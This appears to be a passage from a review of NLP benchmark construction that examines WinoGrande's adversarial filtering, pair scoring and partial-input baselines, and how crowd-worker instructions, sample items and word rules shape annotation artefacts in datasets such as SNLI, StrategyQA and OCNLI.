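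Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) later explained in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* that the algorithm approximates a search through all subsets above a chosen size for the one where such classifiers do worst on items they have not trained on. The number of subsets grows exponentially with the size of the dataset, making it impractical to check them all, so the algorithm instead deletes the most predictable items a slice at a time.

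They also tested AfLite on artificial data with a cue they had planted. They arranged points in concentric circles, which no linear classifier can separate, and gave three quarters of the points extra features that revealed their labels. AfLite removed many of these points, which made the task hard again for a linear classifier, though a more flexible one could still solve it.

### What the filter found

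Sakaguchi and colleagues measured the effect of filtering on WinoGrande by compressing each embedding to a single number. They then compared the distribution of that number between items where the first option is right and items where the second is right. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they separate. It fell from 2.53 before filtering to 0.12 afterwards, while deleting items at random left it at 2.51.

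The check that showed this large drop was not independent. AfLite chose which items to delete using RoBERTa's embeddings, and WinoGrande then measured the separation in those same embeddings. A different model's embeddings might still have separated the two groups.

They also tried a simpler filter based on PMI, the measure that exposed "nobody" and "sleeping" in SNLI. For each pair they added up the PMI between every word of one twin and the label "first option", and subtracted the same sum for the other twin:

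f(t₁, t₂) = Σ PMI(first option; w) over the words w of t₁ − Σ PMI(first option; w) over the words w of t₂

Words that occur equally often in both twins cancel out, so only the changed words count. Keeping just the pairs with a small difference lowered the KL divergence only to 2.42.

The pairs that AfLite deleted suggest why avoiding associations between single words was not enough. In one pair, a monkey "loved" playing with some balls and "ignored" some blocks "because he found them" either "exciting" or "dull". "Exciting" is positive like "loved", so it points to the balls, while "dull" is negative like "ignored", so it points to the blocks. In another pair, William climbs only beginner walls and Jason climbs advanced ones, and the changed word is "weak" or "strong".

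A model could answer both pairs by matching positive words with positive words and negative with negative. No single word reveals the answer, because "exciting" could go with either option in another sentence. Writers had produced both pairs under the instructions, and validators had approved them.

One pair of sentences that survived the filter concerns Robert, who woke at nine, and Samuel, who woke at six. The reader must work out which of them had less time to get ready for school or, in the second sentence, more time. Neither waking time is positive or negative, so matching words by sentiment doesn't give the answer.

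The deletion of the monkey item is debatable. People do play with things they find exciting, and a commonsense benchmark might reasonably test that. Schwartz and Stanovsky's objection to balancing datasets applies here, because the filter removes what is predictable, and some predictable facts are common sense. The better argument for deletion is that the same pattern ran through many items, so a model could answer many of them correctly by learning that one pattern.

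### Did the instruction work?

Sakaguchi and colleagues used a partial-input baseline to check the finished benchmark for word association. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on only the end of each sentence, starting two words before the blank that replaces the pronoun in WinoGrande. An input might be "because the ___ is too large". On the test set, BERT scored 51.9% and RoBERTa 50.0%, where chance is 50%. RoBERTa scored 79.1% when given whole sentences, and humans scored 94.0%, based on the majority vote of three workers.

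The finished test set therefore contained little word association that these two models could use. That is a good result for the whole procedure, but it does not show that the instruction helped, because validators had already rejected 24,000 questions, some presumably for word association, and AfLite had deleted three quarters of the items that reached it.

WinoGrande reports no data collected without the instruction, so we can't tell how much it helped. Measuring its effect would have required a second group of writers who did not receive the instruction, and scores for both groups before validation.

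The evidence for anchor words is no stronger. Sakaguchi and colleagues write that anchors drastically improved writers' creativity and the range of topics in pilot experiments, but they publish no pilot figures. The full collection uses 16,469 different words, but judging whether anchors raised that number would require a comparable set written without them.

Some items solvable by word association also got through all three steps. In *WinoWhat*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) reread the 1,267 development items and removed 82 that did not meet the requirements of a Winograd schema. Their reasons included grammatical errors and sentences solvable with word statistics from a large body of text.

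According to a footnote in the WinoGrande paper, RoBERTa scored 79.1% after training on all the released data, including the items AfLite had deleted, but scored at chance after training on only the 9,248 items AfLite kept. The smaller number of items doesn't explain the drop, because RoBERTa scored 74.7% after training on 10,234 items from the full training set.

RoBERTa therefore learned whatever helped it on the test from a training set that included the deleted items. Those items may be plain, easy examples that teach the task well, or the patterns AfLite was meant to remove may still work on some test items. These scores fit either explanation.

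### Scoring twins together

Twin pairs offer a check that needs no filter. Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, proposed giving a point only if a model answers both twins correctly:

score(pair) = min( score(twin 1), score(twin 2) )

A model that ignores the changed word picks the same option for both twins, which is right for one and wrong for the other. It therefore scores 50% by item and 0% by pair. A model that guesses each answer at random averages 50% by item and 25% by pair.

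Elazar and colleagues trained RoBERTa on WinoGrande and scored it both ways on the development set. They could use only 568 of the 1,267 items, because the others had no twin there. AfLite filters items individually, so it often deleted one twin and kept the other. According to Sakaguchi and colleagues, about a third of the 12,282 items left after filtering had lost their twin this way. In the development set, 55% have no twin, possibly because some twins ended up in different splits.

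On the 284 complete pairs, RoBERTa got 71.5% of the items right (406 of 568), but it got both items right in only 58.5% of the pairs (166). The other 74 correct answers came from pairs in which it got only one item right. In those pairs, about a quarter of the total, it chose the same option both times, as if the changed word made no difference. In the remaining 44 pairs, it switched options but was wrong both times.

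RoBERTa did much better on the items without a twin. It scored 78.3% on the full development set, which implies about 84% on the 699 unpaired items. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the unpaired items may contain artefacts. An ordinary WinoGrande score averages over both kinds of item, so it doesn't show the difference.

Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that a model still earns the point under pair scoring if a cue gives away both twins. This happens when the cue is in the word that changes between them, as with "predators" and "meaty" or "exciting" and "dull". Pair scoring catches models that ignore the changed word but not models that merely associate it with one of the options.

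Elazar and colleagues tested for cues of that kind with two partial-input baselines. One removed both candidates from the sentence, leaving "doesn't fit into because it is too large", and the other kept only the part of the sentence with the pronoun. They then had RoBERTa, trained on complete WinoGrande items, choose between the options. On WinoGrande it got 31.1% of pairs right without the candidates and 22.3% with the partial sentence (chance is 25%). On the expert-written original it got 40.4% and 33.9%.

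WinoGrande therefore seems to have fewer artefacts than the test it imitates. Some may remain, since the baseline scored 31.1%, but with only 284 pairs that is not far above the range expected by chance. The same baseline fell to 17.7% when RoBERTa was trained with a different objective.

Elazar and colleagues also suggest a less flattering explanation for WinoGrande's low partial-input scores. Models learn their associations from ordinary text, and those associations may fail on the dataset's odder sentences. One begins "I bought a steel property at the same time as my wooden property", and the solver has to decide which property was harder. Anchor words and length limits could have contributed to the oddness, though nobody has tested this.

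### Objections to AfLite

AfLite deletes any item that its classifiers predict reliably, whatever the reason. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that this may remove items that are easy but free of artefacts, and their results on SNLI suggest that it does. After filtering, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 62.6%, and human accuracy fell from 88.1% to 77.8%. The smaller training set does not explain RoBERTa's drop, because RoBERTa still scored 88.3% when trained on a random subset of the same size.

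The filter also did not remove every artefact. A RoBERTa model that saw only the hypotheses scored 72.0% on the original SNLI and 48.5% on the filtered version, which is a large drop but still above the 33% or so expected from guessing.

The best evidence for AfLite comes from an experiment in which Le Bras and colleagues trained one RoBERTa model on all 550,000 SNLI items and another on 182,000 that had passed a milder filter. They tested both on items in which the hypothesis repeats an unbroken stretch of the premise but does not follow from it. A model that relies on overlapping words gets these wrong. The model trained on the full dataset scored 28.2%, and the one trained on the filtered set scored 46.3%. The two were about equal on several other tests. Deleting predictable items seems to have reduced reliance on at least one real shortcut without greatly lowering accuracy elsewhere.

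Using a filtered dataset to compare models is riskier. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) applied a version of AfLite to the evaluation items of SNLI, MultiNLI and two commonsense benchmarks. They repeated the filtering with embeddings from 18 models. Stronger filter models generally left harder items. Most models had scored between 80% and 90% on MultiNLI, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model.

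The ranking of the models also changed with the choice of filter. Part of this may be noise, because the scores all lie between 35% and 45%, so a handful of items can change the order. But there was also a consistent bias against the model whose embeddings were used for filtering, which usually fell several places and never rose.

WinoGrande used RoBERTa to filter its items, and RoBERTa was also the best model in the original paper. The 15-point gap between RoBERTa and people was therefore probably wider than it would have been with a neutral filter. The gap is a weaker measure of how hard the items are for other models.

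Phang and colleagues also found that workers had agreed less on the labels of SNLI and MultiNLI items that survived a strong filter. Such items could be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. WinoGrande's validators had already rejected questions with no clear answer, which should limit the problem there, although a majority vote lets some bad items through.

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object to this kind of filtering in principle. A filter can delete every item that tests a skill its own model already has. If RoBERTa reliably answered items that depend on heavy things being hard to lift, for example, those items would disappear, and the benchmark could no longer show that another model gets them wrong. A new model could therefore rank first without making fewer mistakes than the filter's model, as long as its mistakes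 were different.

Bowman and Dahl would rather fix how items are collected than filter them afterwards. WinoGrande did both but reports measurements only for the filter.

### Paraphrasing the items

Rewording an item shows whether a model depends on the item's exact form. Gevers and colleagues paraphrased the WinoGrande development set so that the blank came at the end of every sentence. Five language models drafted the paraphrases, and the researchers chose the best draft for each item and corrected 433 by hand. They then compared ten models' results on the original and paraphrased sentences.

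All ten models scored 6 to 12 points lower on the paraphrases. Llama 2 70B, the best of them on the original items, fell from 78% to 70%. Gevers and colleagues conclude that WinoGrande overestimates the reasoning abilities of language models.

However, the comparison changed the scoring method as well as the wording. For the original sentences, the researchers put each option into the blank and measured how probable the model found the words that followed. Those words are the same for both options, so the two scores can be compared fairly. In the paraphrases nothing follows the blank, so they measured the probability of the option itself. One option may be a more common or longer word than the other, which affects its probability whatever the sentence says. The researchers suggest that the new scoring method may explain part of the drop.

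The paraphrases were not perfect either. In a sample of 100, all three annotators accepted 85. At least one baseline score also looks doubtful. Gemma 2 27B got 66% on the original sentences, less than Gemma 2 9B, although Google had reported 83.7% for the 27B model.

Memorisation is a less likely explanation. Gevers and colleagues found 22 of the development items in the training data of Llama 1, an older model, but the model did not do significantly better on those items. Pythia's training data contained none of the items, yet the larger Pythia models also lost around ten points on the paraphrases.

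A cleaner experiment would give a model each version as an ordinary question with two options and score only its choice. The versions would then differ only in wording. Until somebody does this, WinoWhat is weak evidence that models depended on artefacts in WinoGrande. The models it tested, released between 2022 and 2024, are also much less capable than current ones.

### WinoGrande scores in 2026

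Developers still use the benchmark, mostly for small models. *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?* (2026) compares five experimental models of about 1.7 billion parameters, which score between 54.7% and 58.6% on it. Each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a gap of one or two points between models could easily be due to chance.

*Think Twice* (2026) tests 16 small base models under identical conditions and reports scores between 61.3% and 71.2%. One of them is the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, for which its developers report 85.7%. The two teams presumably presented or scored the items differently. The difference of at least 14 points is larger than any model's drop on the paraphrased development set in WinoWhat, so scores from different reports are comparable only if they use the same method.

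Larger models now score nearly as well as people on WinoGrande. RoBERTa had the best result in 2019, at 79.1%, and GPT-4 reached 87.5% in 2023. The 91.4% reported for Jev in 2026 is 2.6 points below the human score of 94.0%.

Even without a score by pair, we can rule out the old explanation that the model ignored the changed word. Jev's accuracy of 91.4% on the 1,267 development items means about 109 errors. Even if each error fell in a different one of the 284 complete pairs, Jev would have got at least 175 pairs right, or 62%. A model that ignored the changed word would have got none. But Jev could have solved some of those pairs by associating the changed word with one of the options, as "predators" goes with lions, and we couldn't detect this from its accuracy or from a score by pair.

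## What do examples and topic prompts do to what workers write?

Sakaguchi and colleagues thought anchor words made WinoGrande's writers more creative, but they published no figures on the effect. Other researchers have measured some effects of showing writers sample items, a topic or a whole passage before they write. Showing writers any of these is priming, because it influences what they write, whether or not the requester intends it to.

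### Sample items in the instructions

A request for questions that test "temporal common sense" means little to new workers. An example such as "how long did Jack play basketball?" makes the task clear, but it also gives them an opening they can copy, "how long did".

Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, compared the samples in the instructions for 14 benchmarks with the items that workers wrote. For each benchmark, they searched the samples by hand for repeated sequences of two or more words. They merged close variants, such as "how long did" and "how long was", and called the most common result the dominant pattern. On average, the dominant pattern occurred in 72.7% of the samples and 60.5% of the collected items.

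| Benchmark | Dominant pattern | Number of samples | Share of samples | Share of test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC-TACO (durations) | "how long" + "did", "was" etc. | 3 | 100% | 87.6% |
| DROP | "how many" + "yards", "points" etc. | 10 | 70% | 62.5% |
| Quoref | "what is the (first, last, full) name" | 11 | 36.4% | 60% |
| CosmosQA | "what" + "is", "did" etc. | 8 | 87.5% | 38.4% |
| WinoGrande | "because", "so", "while", "since" or "but" + "the" | 19 | 73.7% | 63.1% |

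The averages are somewhat inflated because Parmar and colleagues count MC-TACO's five subsets as separate entries. Each subset had only two or three samples, all of which contained the pattern. Counting MC-TACO once lowers the average for samples to about 65%, and the average for test items from 62% to about 56%.

Some of the patterns are also very broad: English speakers begin many questions with "what is" or "what did" without having seen a sample. Quoref offers stronger evidence that samples influence writers. It tests whether a model can work out which person or thing an expression refers to, and a writer can test that without asking for a name. Yet 60% of its test items ask for one, a higher share than among the samples.

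### Did the samples cause the repetition?

A requester and a writer might both use "how long" simply because it is the obvious way to ask about a duration. Parmar and colleagues reply that writers could also have used "for how much time" or "what is the duration of", but this reply is weak because few people phrase questions that way.

Their better evidence is a small experiment in which ten graduate students in natural language processing wrote five questions for each of two tasks. The share of duration questions that used "how long" rose from 38% when the instructions contained no samples to 68% when they did. For Quoref questions, the share using "what is the name" rose from 8% to 32%. The number of different patterns the students used fell from ten to four for duration questions and from nine to five for Quoref.

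The percentages fit 50 questions per condition, which suggests that all ten students wrote both with and without samples. Parmar and colleagues do not say which condition came first. Students who saw the samples first may have remembered them afterwards, which would shrink the difference, or may have looked for new wordings, which would exaggerate it. The 38% is a rough estimate of how often the task produces "how long" by itself.

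Bagrow (2018), in *Crowd ideation of supervised learning problems*, found a similar effect in a randomised trial with Mechanical Turk workers. The study collected 90 prediction problems, each consisting of a target question about people, such as whether they have a good doctor, and four other questions whose answers might help predict its answer. Every question had to ask for a number or a yes or no. One group of workers saw no example, another saw the target question "Are you obese?", and a third saw "What is your current life savings?"

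The savings question asks for a number, as did 60% of the questions written by workers who saw it, compared with 25% of those written by workers who saw no sample. But workers did not always copy the sample. The obesity question asks for a yes or no, yet 35% of the questions from workers who saw it asked for a number, and these workers proposed fewer problems about health than those who saw no sample.

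The samples also made the questions better. When other workers judged whether the questions were answerable, 92% of ratings were favourable for each group that had seen a sample, compared with 82% for the group that had not. A requester who removes the samples to prevent copying may therefore get more unusable questions. Parmar and colleagues do not report how many of their students' questions were usable.

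### Scores on items without the pattern

When many questions share an opening, the benchmark covers less of the task than its name suggests, and a model trained on the same opening may score higher than it would on the wider task. The repetition is not necessarily an artefact, because an opening such as "How long" doesn't reveal whether something took an hour or a year.

To measure this, Parmar and colleagues divided each of seven of the benchmarks, not including WinoGrande, into items with the dominant pattern and items without it. They used now-obsolete language models from 2019 and 2020 and scored them with F1, which gives partial credit for an answer that shares some words with the right one.

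The researchers first trained the models only on items with the pattern. The smaller version of T5, a Google model, averaged 55.9 on test items with the pattern and 42.2 on those without. These averages include DROP, a test of numerical reasoning, for which they used a specialised model. That model's score fell from 75.7 to 31.8, the largest decline.

When they trained the same model on all of DROP's training items, it scored 76.0 on items with the pattern and 78.9 on items without it, so the items without the pattern were no harder for a model trained on similar ones. Across the seven benchmarks, full training reduced the average gap to four points (56.4 against 52.4). For a larger T5, which they did not test on DROP, the gap was 1.4 points. BART, another language model, had a gap of about five points at both sizes.

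Developers in those years normally trained on everything available, so the smaller gaps better indicate how much published scores were inflated. The main exception is Quoref, where even the larger T5, with full training, scored 92.1 on items with the pattern and 81.1 on the rest. Some of that gap could come from a difference in difficulty, since a name is a short answer that is easy to match exactly.

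This inflation matters less for current models, which usually have not trained on the benchmark. The narrow range of questions is still a problem for them, because a high score on questions about names is weak evidence that a model can handle other kinds of reference.

### How much of WinoGrande's pattern does the format require?

In WinoGrande, 14 of the 19 samples and about 63% of the items contain "because", "so", "while", "since" or "but" followed by "the". Much of this similarity probably comes from the format rather than from copying.

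The writer has to introduce two people or things and then write something that is true of only one of them. A connective such as "because" is the natural way to join the two parts. If the options are objects, the blank usually needs "the" in front of it. "The" is also the most common word in English, so most sentences of 15 to 30 words will contain it.

Parmar and colleagues also searched for the pattern loosely. One of their examples is a sentence about a man who went to the laundromat "since _ had the day off", where the blank and "had" separate "since" from "the".

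Still, the format does not require a connective. In one pair from the original Winograd Schema Challenge, a tree crashes through the roof of a house, and a separate sentence says that the owner has to get it "removed" or "repaired". Counting the pattern in all 273 expert-written questions would give an idea of how often it occurs without WinoGrande's samples, but Parmar and colleagues do not make this comparison.

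Whatever its source, the pattern can hardly reveal the answers, because twins normally contain the same connective and the same "the" but have opposite answers.

The word list in the instructions may have had more influence. The list appears in *niv2 winogrande raw*, a dataset that recasts the writing task as prompts for language models, and has about 40 pairs of contrasting words for items about objects, such as "old" and "new" or "soft" and "hard". Writers could use these as the words that change between the twins, though the instructions also told them to think of others.

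A writer who takes a pair from the list starts with the adjectives and then finds two objects to fit them. This might explain the odd sentence about whether a steel or a wooden property was harder. A simple check would be to count how often the listed words change between twins in WinoGrande.

### Does a required word make people more creative?

The idea behind the anchor words comes from *Creativity from Constraints*, a 2005 book by the psychologist Patricia Stokes. People who can write anything tend to start with whatever comes to mind most easily, which is often a cliché. A constraint rules out some of these easy answers and leaves people with fewer possibilities, which they can explore more thoroughly.

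*The Green Eggs and Ham Hypothesis* (Haught-Tromp, 2016) tested this with greeting cards. In the first experiment, 64 students wrote two-line rhymes for occasions such as a birthday or an apology. Some of the rhymes had to include a given noun, such as "frog" or "vest". Three judges, who did not know the purpose of the study, rated each rhyme's creativity from 1 to 10. Rhymes with a required noun averaged 5.18, and the others 4.29. In the second experiment, 48 students wrote down nouns of their own and then had to use them. Rhymes with these nouns averaged 5.13, and the others 4.36.

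Practising with required nouns also improved the rhymes that did not require one. These averaged 4.80 when students wrote them after the rhymes with nouns, and 3.83 when they wrote them before. So the rhymes with nouns can't have scored higher only because the noun itself, such as a frog in a birthday rhyme, earned extra points.

The ratings show how creative a single rhyme seems. A benchmark needs something else, which is thousands of items that differ from one another. An earlier study by the same psychologist comes closer to measuring that. Haught (2015), in *The Role of Constraints in Creative Sentence Production*, had students write sentences about the same sets of objects, then grouped the sentences for each set by meaning and calculated how unpredictable they were:

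H = − Σ p log₂ p

Here *p* is the share of sentences in each group. H is 0 if every student writes a sentence with the same meaning, and 2 if the sentences divide equally among four meanings.

Students wrote less predictable sentences when they saw line drawings of the objects than when they saw their names. Haught regards a drawing as the stronger constraint because it shows a particular banana, for example, rather than bananas in general. But using an anchor word is more like changing the number of required objects, which made no reliable difference. Sentences were about as predictable when students were given three objects as when they were given two and chose the third.

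In a follow-up experiment, drawings helped when Haught asked students for creative sentences, but not when they wrote the first sentence that came to mind. Workers paid by the piece have reason to write whatever comes to mind first.

Haught-Tromp also cites research in which constraints helped only motivated people, and other studies in which rewards and the expectation of being judged reduced creativity. Mechanical Turk workers were paid, and requesters judged every assignment. Oppenlaender, Milland and colleagues (2020), in *Creativity on Paid Crowdsourcing Platforms*, report that some researchers doubt whether the marketplace suited creative work, because it was best at short tasks with checkable answers.

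The greeting-card experiments also added one noun to a fairly open task, while WinoGrande's writers had to use their anchor word and follow rules about length, overlap and content. Haught-Tromp warns that too many constraints can leave no room for creativity.

An anchor can give a writer a new topic, but the writer may still use it in a familiar structure, as a pair in *niv2 winogrande raw* shows. The anchor is "vitamin E oil", a topic few people would have thought of without a prompt. The writer made up two people, one who has fun making the oil and one who doesn't, because "_ thinks it is" an easy process or, in the twin, a complicated one. But "fun" goes with "easy", just as "loved" went with "exciting" in the monkey pair that AfLite deleted.

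### Very short prompts

Two later question-answering benchmarks relied on short prompts to get varied questions. One is StrategyQA, which Geva, Khashabi and colleagues built with Mechanical Turk workers and described in *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (2021). The title question mentions no dates, so to answer it a model has to infer that it should compare Aristotle's lifetime with the date of the laptop's invention.

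Each writer received the title of a popular Wikipedia page, such as "silk", with a short description and a required answer, yes or no. The writer had to write a question about that term with that answer, and list the facts needed to answer it. Geva and colleagues did not show a whole passage because they expected writers to borrow its words.

The resulting StrategyQA questions are much less repetitive than those in HotpotQA, a comparable benchmark whose writers did see passages. The most common three-word sequence occurs in about 1% of StrategyQA's questions and 9.2% of HotpotQA's. HotpotQA's questions are longer, averaging 13.7 words against fewer than 10, but that gives each question only about one and a half times as many three-word sequences, too few to explain the difference. In samples of 739 questions, StrategyQA covered 571 different combinations of topic categories and HotpotQA covered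 356.

The short prompt may be only part of the explanation, because Geva and colleagues also used models to filter questions. They rejected a question if at least four of five fixed models answered it correctly, or if all three models in a second group did. They retrained the second group after every 1,000 questions. Together, the two filters removed more than half of the questions the writers produced.

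Geva and colleagues also recruited new writers throughout to add variety, but they had only 29 in all, compared with 84 for OpenBookQA. They released the 3,305 rejected questions, so anyone can check whether these are more repetitive than the accepted ones. If not, the filter doesn't explain the variety.

StrategyQA's writers, like SNLI's, knew the required answer before they started writing, which could have introduced artefacts. A RoBERTa model that received the questions without Wikipedia text scored 63.6%, compared with 53.9% for always giving the more common answer. The gap is not clear evidence of artefacts, because the model saw the whole question and may have known some of the facts.

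For *TyDi QA*, a benchmark covering 11 languages, Clark, Choi and colleagues (2020) asked people to write questions they did not know the answers to. Each writer saw the first 100 characters of a Wikipedia article and asked something they wanted to know that those characters did not answer. The question could be only loosely related to the prompt, so a writer who saw the start of the article on apples might ask what disease Steve Jobs died of. The researchers then searched Google for a Wikipedia article that might contain the answer.

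The English questions in TyDi QA have a more even mix of opening words than those in SQuAD, a reading test whose question writers saw the answers. In TyDi QA, 30% of questions begin with "what", compared with 51% in SQuAD, and 10% are yes-or-no questions, compared with less than 1% in SQuAD.

Because of this freedom, many of the questions have no answer in the article. Annotators found a passage with the answer for half of the English questions and only 24% of the Kiswahili ones. The method also would not work for WinoGrande, because a writer must know both answers to write two sentences with opposite answers.

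### Writing with the passage in view

For SQuAD (2016), workers read paragraphs from Wikipedia and wrote more than 100,000 questions about their contents. Suppose a paragraph says "The bridge opened in 1932 after eight years of construction." A worker who has just read this might well ask "In what year did the bridge open?", while someone who is curious about the bridge might ask "How old is it?"

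A model can answer the writer's question by finding the sentence that contains "bridge" and "open" and picking out the year. To answer the curious person's question, it has to connect age with an opening date. Clark and colleagues attribute the difference to priming, since people who can see the answer tend to reuse its words and grammar. The overlap is an artefact because a model can use it to find the answer without understanding the question.

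English questions in XQuAD share an average of 1.52 words with the 200 characters of text around the answer, compared with 0.38 in TyDi QA. Translation can't explain this fourfold difference, because XQuAD's English questions are originals from 1,190 SQuAD items. Question length could explain some of it, because longer questions have more words to share and the count does not adjust for this.

Clark and colleagues cite a 2019 study of how much the overlap helps, which found that systems relying mostly on shared words did well on datasets whose writers had seen the answers, while more powerful models had an advantage on the other datasets. They also observed in 2020 that models had mostly solved SQuAD but not Natural Questions, a dataset of real users' questions. That comparison is less convincing, because Natural Questions is hard for people too. One person's answers scored only 57 F1 against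 five other people's on its short-answer task.

SNLI's writers also had their source text in view, which may be why some of them wrote entailed hypotheses using only the premise's words.

### Changing the samples during collection

Parmar and colleagues recommend that requesters vary the examples they show, for instance by collecting good, varied items from earlier writers and giving each new writer a different random selection. They also recommend counting word patterns during collection and comparing them with the examples, so that the requester can step in before one phrase dominates. They tested neither suggestion. *LINGO* (2023) builds on the same concern with a visual method for reducing bias in instructions.

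Adding more samples does not seem to be enough. WinoGrande had 19, the most of any benchmark that Parmar and colleagues examined. Quoref had 11, ROPES 14 and ClariQ 18, and in all three the dominant pattern was even more common in the training data than in the samples. The samples have to differ in form, because 19 sentences with the same structure only make that structure look more like a requirement.

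The closest thing to a test of rotating samples comes from paraphrasing. *Effects of diversity incentives on sample diversity and downstream model performance* (2024) summarises crowd studies in which workers saw the most distinctive paraphrases by earlier workers. Their own paraphrases became more varied, and models trained on those paraphrases performed better. But test items, unlike paraphrases, need one right answer, so showing their writers unusual samples might lead to both more variety and more mistakes.

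StrategyQA used retrained models to reject questions whose answers had become predictable from earlier ones. This partly substituted for counting patterns, but it would not have stopped a hundred writers from using the same opening if that opening gave no clue to whether the answer was yes or no.

A direct experiment would randomly assign writers to see fixed examples, rotating examples or no examples, then compare how repetitive their items are and how many pass validation. At WinoGrande's rates, collecting 500 pairs from each of the three groups would cost $600 in total, and having three validators check every question would add $270, before the marketplace's fee. Using a partial-input baseline to compare the groups' artefacts would require more items, because a classifier would learn little from the 1,000 questions in each group.

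## Do rules about words and sentence structure reduce artefacts?

Requesters can also ban words and sentence patterns that give answers away. For some of these rules, researchers have compared items collected with the rule and without it. They have not made this direct comparison for anchor words.

### Requiring an unlikely word

Han, Kim and Oh (2020), in *Reducing Annotation Artifacts in Crowdsourcing Datasets for Natural Language Processing*, first had 15 Mechanical Turk workers write hypotheses under instructions like SNLI's. Each worker wrote 45 sentences, one per label for each of the same 15 captions. The researchers then found the word with the lowest PMI for each label, counting only words that occurred more than ten times. A second group of 15 workers had to include such a word. For example, if "outside" rarely occurred in contradictions, a writer might have to use it in one. A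 third group could choose one of five such words.

The paper's abstract describes the rule as a ban on telltale words, but in the experiment workers had to include a given word. The researchers measured artefacts by how far a hypothesis-only classifier's accuracy exceeded random guessing.

| Rule | Accuracy above chance | Mean time for 45 sentences | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 points | 23 min 35 s | $12.57 |
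| One required word | 9.7 points | 53 min 15 s | $6.76 |
| One word out of five | 11.1 points | 38 min 30 s | $9.35 |

Requiring a particular word cut the classifier's advantage by about half but more than doubled the writing time. Four of the 15 workers commented that it sometimes seemed impossible to use the word, and entailments were the hardest to write. Han and colleagues paid each worker in this group $6, compared with $5 in the first group. Matching the first group's hourly rate would have cost about $11 per worker, or 25 cents per sentence instead of 13.

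The difference in artefacts is less certain than the difference in writing time. Han and colleagues trained and tested the classifier 100 times on each group's sentences and compared the two sets of scores, which gave a very small p-value. But repeating the test on the same sentences can't show whether another 15 writers would have produced similar ones. With so few writers, one person's habits can affect the result. The comparison of writing times treats each worker as one observation, so it does not have this problem. The gap between one required word and a choice of five (9.7 against 11.1 points) was not statistically significant even when the scores from repeated runs were compared.

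A required word could also become a cue itself if every entailment had to contain the same one, because a classifier could then recognise entailments by that word alone. Han and colleagues do not say whether the word changed from caption to caption. The low score suggests that this was not a serious problem, but a classifier trained on at most 675 sentences may miss cues that it would find in a larger dataset.

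Some artefacts also remained despite the rule. A classifier trained on the first group's sentences still beat chance by 7.6 points on the second group's. Han and colleagues suggest that some artefacts are grammatical, so a rule about single words does not remove them.

### Banning words round by round

Banning a word leaves writers more freedom than requiring one. Larson and colleagues tried a ban in 2020, when they paid workers to paraphrase requests that people might make to a chatbot. According to *ChatGPT to Replace Crowdsourcing of Paraphrases for Intent Classification* (2023), the first round had no banned words. Some workers had to avoid three words that earlier paraphrases had overused in the second round, and six in the third. Other workers in both rounds had no banned words, for comparison.

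According to *Effects of diversity incentives on sample diversity and downstream model performance*, banning words made the paraphrases more varied and improved the models trained on them. This is only indirect evidence about artefacts. In a request to a bank's chatbot, "balance" is a good clue to what the customer wants, and banning it makes writers find other ways to ask. In NLI, by contrast, the aim is to stop words such as "sleeping" from predicting a label when they should not.

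Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to NLI in *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?* Linguists examined the items during collection and adjusted the task. In each round they banned five to seven words that had a high PMI with a label. They also offered writers 12 optional challenges. The researchers compared the resulting items with a baseline collected without linguists. In a third version, writers could also talk to the linguists in a chatroom, but this made no measurable difference to the data.

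The linguists' involvement made the items harder for models without lowering their quality. The evidence from hypothesis-only classifiers is borderline, with a p-value of 0.049 against the usual threshold of 0.05. The design also can't separate the effects of the bans and the challenges, because the same writers received both.

The bans may have only a small effect, because hypothesis-only classifiers combine many weak cues and banning half a dozen words leaves most of them in place. A writer who can't use "never" still has to make the sentence false, and may settle on another word that works for almost any premise.

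### Fewer negations, more "only"

A Chinese dataset shows what can happen when writers have to avoid negation. Hu, Richardson and colleagues (2020), in *OCNLI*, hired 145 language students from Chinese universities to write about 56,000 NLI pairs. They varied the instructions in four ways:

1. Write one hypothesis per label, as in MultiNLI.
2. Write three hypotheses per label, in the hope that writers would run out of easy ideas.
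3. Write three per label, with encouragement to vary them and avoid negation in contradictions, and a bonus for those who did.
4. Write three per label, with negation allowed in only one of the three contradictions. Hu and colleagues made random checks and paid less for violations.

Hu and colleagues found that asking for more sentences, by itself, increased the artefacts, particularly the use of negation in contradictions. *Méiyǒu* ("no" or "not") occurred 912 times in the second set, 721 of them in contradictions.

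When writers received encouragement and a bonus, *méiyǒu* no longer appeared in the three word-label pairs with the highest PMI. The Chinese words for "any" and "ever" still did, and they occurred almost always in contradictions. Since these words often accompany a negation, as in "not any" or "not ever", writers probably still used some negation.

Under the strict limit, the three strongest links no longer included any negating words, but they did include two forms of "only". One form appeared in contradictions in 179 of its 216 uses, and the other in 207 of 280. "Only" is an easy way to make a sentence false. For example, if a premise mentions China and Japan, "only China" contradicts it.

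"Only" may have been a cue all along rather than a replacement for "not". Hu and colleagues list just the top three links for each set, so "only" could have ranked just below the negating words before the limit removed them. In English, "only" is a strong cue even without such a limit. In a sample of entailments and contradictions from MultiNLI's government documents, 215 of the 249 hypotheses with "only" were contradictions. Comparing how often "only" occurred in contradictions before and after the limit would help show whether writers switched.

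The new cue also reveals fewer answers than the old one. The two forms of "only" occurred about three times per 100 hypotheses under the strict limit, while *méiyǒu* occurred about seven times per 100 in the second set. The limit could therefore have reduced artefacts even if some writers switched words.

The hypothesis-only scores do not show whether the rules reduced artefacts, because Hu and colleagues do not report them separately for the four sets of instructions. Their test items all come from the third and fourth sets, the two meant to reduce negation. RoBERTa still labelled 65.0% of these items correctly from the hypothesis alone, compared with 38.1% for always choosing the most common label. Many cues clearly remained, although the score does not isolate the effect of the rules, because part of the model's training data came from the other two sets.

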